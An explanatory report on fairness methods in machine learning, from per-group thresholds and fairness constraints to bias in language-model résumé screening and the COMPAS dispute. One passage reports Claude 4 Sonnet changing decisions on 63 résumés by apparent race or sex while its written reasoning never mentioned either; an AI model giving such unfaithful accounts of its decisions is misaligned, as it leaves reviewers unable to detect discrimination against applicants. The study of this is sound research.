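Nobody knows the right penalty for violating a fairness condition in advance, so the algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty if the gap is too large, and trains again. When there are several groups or conditions, each has its own penalty, or multiplier. According to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), the algorithm puts more weight on whichever condition the model violates most. Each new set of penalties changes how much the individual training records count. In practice, this is much like repeated reweighing, with weights that depend on the model's behaviour.

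The method requires data on people's sex or race during training but not when the finished model scores someone, so an employer does not have to ask applicants for it. A drawback is that it requires access to the training process. Another is that it produces a mixture of models, and the software picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical applications could get different answers.

### Setting a separate threshold for each group

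The invented hiring model from earlier shows how post-processing works. Suppose it used a threshold of 70 for everybody, and that other thresholds would have these effects:

| Group and threshold | Suitable applicants recommended | Unsuitable applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A, 80 | 70% | 10% |
| A, 70 | 80% | 20% |
| A, 40 | 100% | 70% |
| B, 70 | 50% | 6% |
| B, 55 | 80% | 30% |

An employer that wants only equal opportunity can keep the threshold at 70 for Group A and set it at 55 for Group B, which gives suitable applicants in both groups an 80% chance of passing. Equalised odds also requires unsuitable applicants in both groups to pass at the same rate, but at these thresholds 20% pass in Group A and 30% in Group B. None of the thresholds for Group A gives both 80% and 30%.

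Hardt and colleagues solve this by drawing lots. For each applicant from Group A, the software uses the threshold of 80 with a probability of two-thirds and the threshold of 40 with a probability of one-third:

suitable: 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 100% = 80%

unsuitable: 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70% = 30%

The model now satisfies equalised odds, but someone from Group A who scores 79 has the same one-in-three chance in the lottery as someone who scores 41. The lottery makes the choices in Group A as unreliable as those in Group B, without helping Group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that this loss of reliability gives an employer a reason to collect better data.

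The employer may not need the lottery if it can tolerate a small difference between the groups' rates. In an example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), allowing a gap of five points removed the need for any randomness.

A more serious obstacle is that the software has to know each applicant's group and hold the groups to different standards. Kamiran and Calders saw a contradiction in using sex to make decisions that are not supposed to depend on sex. They also worried about organisations that have to defend such decisions in court.

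### Collecting better data or choosing another label

In the example above, the scores were worse at telling suitable from unsuitable applicants in Group B. Changing the threshold can't fix that, but new information might. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if the borrower lost their job. The bank has no data on this. Family support happens to vary with ethnicity, so using ethnicity makes the predictions more accurate, but it is illegal. If the bank could find out how much support each borrower's family would give, it would have less reason to guess from ethnicity, but such support is hard to observe or measure.

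Better data also helps with a problem that statistics about a model's results can't solve. Hardt and colleagues compare two imaginary situations. In one, the score relies on a characteristic that reveals a person's group, such as the languages they speak at home. In the other, it relies on something that directly affects the outcome, such as whether a borrower has enough money to repay. Most people would judge these differently, but the researchers constructed versions of the two in which the scores, outcomes and group memberships had exactly the same statistical pattern. Any test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both. Telling them apart requires finding out what the variables mean and how they affect each other.

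Adding more records of the same kind can fix a smile detector, but it cannot correct a bad label. All the methods described so far treat the label as true, except reweighing, which corrects only its average for each group. Replacing a bad label can reduce bias much more, as switching from cost to illness did in the health-care case.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Whether a fairer model must be less accurate depends first on the definition of fairness. A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, because it would make no errors in either group, but it would fail demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differed.

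Kamiran and Calders worked out the price of demographic parity for such a perfect model. If the total number of people selected stays the same, then:

accuracy lost = 2 × (share in group A) × (share in group B) × (reduction in the gap)

If the ratings of the 50 men and 50 women in the earlier example were correct, closing the 40-point gap would lower accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. The employer would have to turn down ten suitable men and hire ten unsuitable women, making 20 mistakes in 100 decisions.

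Because real models make mistakes, a developer can make their decisions fairer with less loss of accuracy than if the models were perfect. A model's scores show which decisions are close calls, and changing those loses little accuracy because the model was barely better than a guess on them. Each further change loses more accuracy as the developer runs out of close calls.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects. Three came from work with governments:

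- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to decide which apartment buildings and other shared housing to inspect first.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.

The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, to find 1,000 projects that were likely to go unfunded.

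The researchers compared recall, the share of people or projects in need that each list included. In Kansas, the original models' recall was often 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to make recall equal. They chose the thresholds using one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do in practice.

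The adjustment brought recall for Black and white people in Kansas close to equal. In all four programmes, the share of the list that actually needed help changed by less than one percentage point. These changes were not statistically significant, but there were few time periods to compare, especially in El Salvador, so a small drop in that share could have gone unnoticed.

The adjustment reduced accuracy so little because it swapped people with similar risks. Suppose half the people near the bottom of the Kansas list would return to jail. If the county replaces 40 white people near the cut-off with 40 Black people who are about as likely to return, the list stays about as accurate. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that short lists make this easier, because there are plenty of people in need on either side of the cut-off. A programme with room for most applicants might have to make larger changes.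 Accuracy could also fall further if the model predicts much less well for one group.

Measured accuracy can be misleading when the labels are biased. If managers underrated women, a model that recommends more women will match their ratings less often and appear less accurate, even if it is better at finding good employees. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in such cases.

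### Comparing the methods

Cruz and Hardt ran one of the largest comparisons. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using four ordinary types of model and five fairness methods. Two of the methods were pre-processing and three were in-processing. Most of the data came from a US Census Bureau survey, and the tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance. They compared error rates across racial groups.

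They thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to thresholds for two reasons. Researchers often built a new method on a better underlying model, then credited the method with the improvement. Researchers also tended to require exactly equal error rates from thresholds but allow other methods a small gap.

To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model that had been through a fairness method and reset its thresholds to maximize accuracy alone. They call this "unprocessing", and it shows how good the underlying scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its threshold for each group to allow larger or smaller gaps in error rates.

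This one model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap. The in-processing methods came closest, while one of the pre-processing methods could produce small gaps but only with a steep loss of accuracy. However, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores in three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest this may be partly because these methods use extra computing.

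Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the threshold method, but the study's code and results are public, so others can check them. The study's limited scope matters more. It covered only tables of data, not images or text, its only fairness goal was equal error rates, and it did not test reweighing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) notes that pre-processing has received less attention than the other approaches and lacks standard tests, and it introduces FairPrep, software for running them.

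Results for images may be less encouraging. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a computer vision study in which fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making performance worse for all of them, and notes that researchers had not studied tabular data in the same way.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many US lenders use neither thresholds nor constraints. The law forbids them to base a decision on race, and Black and colleagues' interviewees said that firms often take this to mean they should not use data on race at any point in building a model. But US law can also penalise a lender for a neutral-looking rule with unequal results, if another rule would serve the business equally well and produce a smaller disparity. This gives lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well but has a smaller gap in selection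 rates.

Such models often exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. For example, ten people might apply for loans, five men and five women, with three in each group who would repay. One model wrongly approves a man and wrongly rejects a woman, so it approves four men and two women. Another wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects another, so it approves three men and three women. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants. The second is less discriminatory by the usual legal measure, although it wrongly rejects a man whom the first approves.

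*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers already create many alternative versions of a model. They try different variables, training settings and ways of filling in missing data, then keep the most accurate version. To search for a fairer model, they only need to also record the disparity of each version. The paper says the law should require companies to do this search, because rejected applicants have neither the data nor the money to do it themselves.

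Retraining a model can change the gap in selection rates between groups, even when only the random choices in training differ. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models this way thousands of times with lending, employment and mortgage data. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%.

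They also worked out that a company can reasonably stop training new models once the expected benefit of one more is too small to justify the cost. That benefit can't be greater than the chance that the new model beats the best so far multiplied by the most it could improve on it. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points and the chance of beating it is at most 5%, another attempt will gain at most 0.4 points on average. In the experiments, after about 60 models, each new one brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent and cost a small fraction of a cent to train.

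These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each model was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 records, while lenders may have millions. Larger datasets tend to produce models that are more alike and cost more to train. A model can also have a small gap on the test data by luck, and a search for the smallest gap will tend to pick such models.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, use an absurd example to show why results have to hold up on new data. A rule that approves only the past borrowers who repaid, plus every new applicant, is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but no bank could use it. The three researchers also proved that finding a fairer model of equal quality can be impossibly slow in the worst case, though they think practical searches will usually work.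 In some of their tests, randomly varying a model reduced the disparity on unseen data without making the model worse.

In practice, lenders' searches are often much more limited. Most lenders who described their methods to Black and colleagues remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. This is a weak test if several variables carry the same information, because removing one leaves the others in place. A few firms build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best.

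Firms also disagree about how much performance they can give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some accept a model within one or two percentage points of the original, and others accept anything that still beats the version they used before. Some modellers refuse any loss. One interviewee in *The Fair Lending Model* objected that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, so they could hardly call a similar loss unacceptable when it would reduce discrimination.

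### Which stage gives the most for the least effort?

Separate thresholds for each group have the strongest evidence where an organisation trusts its label and may legally use group membership in its decisions. They are quick to apply and need no access to the training process, whereas in Cruz and Hardt's tests, training with the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

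*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the more traditional view that in-processing usually achieves the best balance, because it pursues accuracy and fairness together. Cruz and Hardt's results on tabular data are hard to reconcile with this view. But a threshold rule that uses a person's group has more information to work with, an advantage Kamiran and Calders noted in 2011. If the law or the organisation's own policy forbids such a rule, a fairness constraint is the more promising choice.

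Searching among ordinary models is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it may not be enough. In an initial test with the Kansas data, Rodolfa and colleagues compared a large set of models and found significant disparities in all of them. Choosing the best of them would have left disparities that adjusting the thresholds largely removed.

Checking the label should still come first. A hospital that equalised its errors in predicting cost would still send help to the wrong patients. The check only takes someone who knows what the organisation is trying to achieve and has data to compare the label against, not a new algorithm. It is harder to say how much effort should go into collecting better data. Cruz and Hardt, like Hays and colleagues, took the available records and labels as given, so their results don't show whether a month spent improving an employer's records would do more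 good than an afternoon spent adjusting thresholds.

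## What can be changed in a large language model?

An employer can automate part of its recruitment by giving a general-purpose language model a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The model's developer never chose a label such as "good hire" and may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring, because people also use it to write poems and answer medical questions. Reweighing and fairness constraints need a label and a record of each person's group, and the developer has neither. The résumé still contains many clues to the applicant's group, such as a name, a college or a turn of phrase.

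If the employer asks for a score out of 100, it can still set separate thresholds where the law allows, but this corrects only that score. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) followed the same applicants through several tasks. The study used twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

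All five models gave the male versions higher salaries, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men, so a developer who tested those alone would have thought the problem was small. Some of the salary gap came from the adjectives the researchers used, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where they could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

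### Choosing the training text

The first thing a developer can change is the text used in the first round of training. The developer can drop hateful pages, loosen a filter that removes too much writing in dialect, or add text from groups that appear too rarely. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Adding more of it should help a model understand the dialect, but doesn't change the descriptions of its speakers in other documents.

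How often a name appears in text may also affect who gets picked. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women on 554 publicly available résumés, and measured how close each résumé was to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They then checked whether the groups were equally represented among the closest 10% of résumés for each job. This gave 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

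White-associated names were ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men were ahead of Black men in every direct comparison.

However, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about five and a half times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. At least part of the 85.1% figure therefore depends on how common a name is, so it does not show that these models simply rank Black applicants lower. An applicant with a rare name is at a disadvantage whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

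Wilson and Caliskan (2025) leave out this reversal in their summary for general readers, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, but they note that deleting names would leave other proxies, such as locations and word choice. Their original paper cites a finding that words like "volunteered" are more common in women's résumés and words like "competed" are more common in men's.

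### Training on matched pairs

After the first round of training, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. These examples can be counterfactual pairs. The developer takes a sentence such as "Maria led a team of nine engineers", makes a copy with the name changed to Martin, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. If the model gives Maria a 52% chance of an interview and Martin 60%, the training penalises the 8-point difference.

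This is much like a fairness constraint, but nobody needs to know whether Maria would be good at the job. The developer has to decide what to swap, because pairs that differ only in names don't directly train the model on colleges or dialects. The two answers should also sometimes differ, such as when Maria and Martin ask a doctor about the same symptom.

### Preference training and hidden prejudice

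Training on people's preferences between answers can remove open prejudice and leave a less visible kind in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some were translations of each other, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models what each writer was like and what job the writer might do, without mentioning race. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

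The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of other defendants. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of these speakers and 22.8% of the others. Courts don't decide cases this way, but employers do read what applicants write.

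To see what preference training had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the question named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect was the only sign of the speaker's race. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more hidden prejudice.

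Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers have been filtering out and training away the racism they know about, and that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally. Pairs of messages that say the same thing in each dialect could fill that gap. The reward models that stand in for human raters during preference training may also need changing. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that they tend to give lower scores to text in African American English.

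Tests that ask about groups openly can miss this kind of problem. On the stereotype test BBQ, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying it lacked the information to judge. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted a more indirect test that psychologists use on people. They gave eight models (two from OpenAI, two Claude 3 models and four based on Llama) a list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asked them to write one of the labels next to each word.

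bias = (share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of "boy" words that fit the stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects between girls and boys. Five of the seven subjects it assigned to girls were humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to boys were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across all the models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

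A word association harms nobody by itself, and a model can't detect a stereotype it hasn't learned, so the researchers also tested decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Forcing a choice between two people makes a slight tendency visible, but it may exaggerate the effect the bias would have when an employer considers each applicant separately.

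### What newer models do

Those models are now old, and their successors give different results on some tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to call applicants for a phone interview. They used real job adverts and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, identical except that one had a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name.

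GPT-3.5, the oldest model, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. An earlier field experiment found a smaller gap of 1.6 points among big US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points for a small Llama model. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think changes in preference training and similar methods explain the reversal, but their audit can't confirm this because it measured only the models' answers.

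These results seem to conflict with the salary estimates, which favoured men. Both studies tested DeepSeek models, though perhaps different versions. One produced a yes for women 2.12 points more often than for men, and the other estimated higher pay for men. A model can apparently favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another.

Many newer models also work through a problem in writing before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes with and without this reasoning:

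| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced bias a great deal in two model families and hardly at all in the others. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of that drop. The test covers only associations, and reasoning has reduced bias less reliably when models make hiring decisions.

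### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, which an employer can do in its prompt without the developer's help. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, where the prompt contained little besides the candidate's details, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps in interview rates.

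Then they kept the fairness instructions in the prompt and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

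The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks cut Meta's own language about welcoming "people from all backgrounds", which had seemed a likely cause. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who checked that reasoning would have found nothing to object to.

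The wording of a job advert can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in adverts. When the adverts contained coded exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black applicants, with almost no difference between men and women.

### Editing the model's activations

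Karvonen and Marks's own remedy acts inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find the pattern that corresponds to a concept by comparing texts that differ only in that concept. For race, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many short texts that signal either a Black or a white person, and average the activations for each set.
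2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, so that the most variable ones do not dominate, and scale the whole list to a length of one. The result is the direction for race, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and find the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, measure how far its activations, *v*, lie along the direction, and move them to the midpoint.

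The last step is a single formula:

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here *v·u* is the distance along the direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which vary equally, and the averages were (6, 4) for white applicants and (2, 4) for Black applicants. Only the first number differs, so the direction is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 4. A new résumé with activations of (5, 9) becomes (4, 9). Every applicant's first number becomes 4, while the second, which holds other information, doesn't change. In a real model the direction is spread over thousands of numbers, and the software makes the same correction for sex, at every word and in every layer.

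In the realistic hiring tests, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. When a college revealed the applicant's race, the models had favoured applicants with links to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference too, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction.

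The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for one version of Gemma 3. Using the midpoint matters because Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers when Karvonen and Marks removed the direction completely, by setting it to zero.

This is the most promising remedy for hiring bias, but the evidence comes mainly from one study of four open models. The study compared only Black applicants with white ones and men with women, and its prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks note that Nguyen and Tan, who edited activations differently, cut bias by only about half and got poor results with new prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a related technique to dialect.

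The method also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but one that pays to use GPT or Claude over the internet does not, and would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

### When a model should notice differences

Efforts to reduce bias can overshoot. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as did most of the gaps in the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues consider this no better than the original bias, since an equally qualified applicant still loses out because of a name.

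A model can also go too far and ignore differences that matter. As examples, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite pictures of racially diverse Nazis made by Google's Gemini and an answer in which Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group identically.

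So they wrote 16,000 questions, in eight sets of 2,000. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it does not. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

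Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly picks out a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 for difference awareness.

GPT-4o and a version of Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 on the usual fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness (distinguishing between groups when appropriate) and contextual awareness (doing so only when appropriate). Across the ten models in the study, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias nearly always lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model might correctly say that women are overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after being told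 to avoid bias.

Some of the "right" answers are disputable. Four of the sets deal with facts or law, but the other four depend on values, such as whether there should be more effort to recruit Black management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that question differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that match their purposes and values. The drop in accuracy on factual questions is harder to dismiss.

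Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four question sets that depend on values. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They therefore used a prompt that makes the model decide whether group differences matter in the situation before answering. This prompt gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

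The first step often went wrong, though. Differences mattered in exactly half the questions, but Kimi-K2.6 judged that they mattered in 98.9% of one set and 0.05% of another. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct judgement, the final answers improved in two sets and hardly changed in the other two.

### What the developer can promise and what the employer has to test

A developer can make changes that benefit every user, such as including more dialects in its training text and preference data. It can also publish the results of hiring tests and the prompts it used. It can't guarantee equal treatment in a particular employer's process, because a few lines about the company in the prompt can create a gap between groups. It also can't safely build every correction into a general model. Removing the influence of sex makes sense for résumé screening, but it could make a model's medical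 advice worse.

The employer therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt, job advert and selection rule it plans to use, and every output it will rely on. Paired résumés suit this well because they need no label, but a small test can be misleading. GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, and favoured the white applicant in about two-thirds of those. An employer that tested 200 pairs would expect about 12 to differ, perhaps 8 favouring the white applicant and 4 favouring the other, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 pairs, it would expect a split of roughly 200 to 90, which is very unlikely to be chance.

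Including a version of each résumé without a name is useful because a comparison between named groups could miss an effect of having any name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a Gemini model that gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. This difference would matter if only some applications arrived with the names removed.

The employer should repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model. In less than three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no clear gap. Even a large test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Pairs that differ only in names, for example, would not have revealed the prejudice against dialect. To find bias that such tests miss, the employer also has to compare how often real applicants from each group reach the shortlist.

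## Why do fixes to data and models fall short?

An organisation that compares its results across groups first has to decide which results should be equal, because it usually can't equalise all of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

It applies to any model that flags people, for instance as likely to commit another crime. The terms, each measured within one group, are:

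- *p*, the base rate: the share of people who go on to reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: here, the share of reoffenders the model did not flag
- FPR, the false positive rate: here, the share of everyone else that it flagged

The equation follows from counting. In a group of 300 people with a base rate of 0.5, 150 reoffend. A model with a false negative rate of 0.3 flags 70% of them, or 105. If its PPV is 0.6, those 105 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 70 people who do not reoffend. That is 70 of the 150 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%.

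Suppose another group of 300 people has a base rate of 0.2 and the same PPV and false negative rate. In this group, 60 people reoffend, and the model flags 42 of them. It also flags 28 of the 240 people who don't reoffend, or about 12%. The model finds reoffenders equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but it is four times as likely to flag someone who doesn't reoffend in the group with the higher base rate.

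### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about this concerned COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

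| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because both kinds of error disadvantaged them. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated by race. Both sides' figures were roughly right. The recidivism rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose higher-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

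Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. All three can hold together only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software.

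The data had problems too. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had built their dataset incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the PPVs but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains. The figures also count arrests, not crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI data showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and everything calculated from them are wrong.

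Still, when measures conflict, some choices are better than others. Chouldechova finds that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to give Black and white defendants the same false positive rate while keeping the PPVs equal. Letting the PPVs differ a little has a much smaller downside and allows a wide range of error rates. An agency can do this by setting a separate threshold for each group, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best option in some cases.

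The best option depends on what the score is for. If a high score keeps someone in jail before trial, a false positive takes away a harmless person's freedom, which is a strong reason to equalise false positive rates. If a high score brings help, false negatives matter more. Better predictions also reduce the conflict. If the PPV in the invented example rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the false positive rates would fall from 47% and 12% to about 8% and 2%.

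The conflict is also no excuse for a tool that fails its own developer's test. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The rest of the decision

Even if everyone agrees on a measure of fairness, it will usually describe only the model's output, which is one step in a decision. Andrew Selbst and colleagues made this objection in 2019. Computer scientists work by abstraction, which means defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. This is a sensible way to build software, but whether a decision is fair also depends on the officials, rules and institutions outside the component.

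Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report on Dutch practice, mentions a case where decisions made outside the model mattered a great deal. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, sent inspectors to check whether students lived away from their parents, as they claimed. When staff chose students for home visits by hand, they picked those with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin. Equalising a model's risk scores would not have changed those choices.

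This is a good reason to measure the whole process, which an organisation can do by comparing who is finally hired, fined or visited, as well as who gets a high score. Some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed wanted to do that. The best remedy may then lie outside the model. One interviewee pointed out that some groups face more checks because they more often leave out documents or don't know that they owe a payment, and clearer information could prevent that. But an engineer who can retrain a model in a day has no power to rewrite an agency's letters or its inspection policy.

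### Equality at somebody's expense

An organisation can close a gap between groups by helping the group that does worse or by harming the group that does better, and either approach can satisfy most fairness formulas equally well. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, officials could equalise the false positive rates by raising the white rate from 23% to the Black rate of 45%. COMPAS would then wrongly rate about 320 more white defendants as higher risk, without helping any Black defendants.

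Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that fairness methods often do it by default, and Weerts gives the same warning. The lottery that Hardt and colleagues used to satisfy equalised odds is a mild example.

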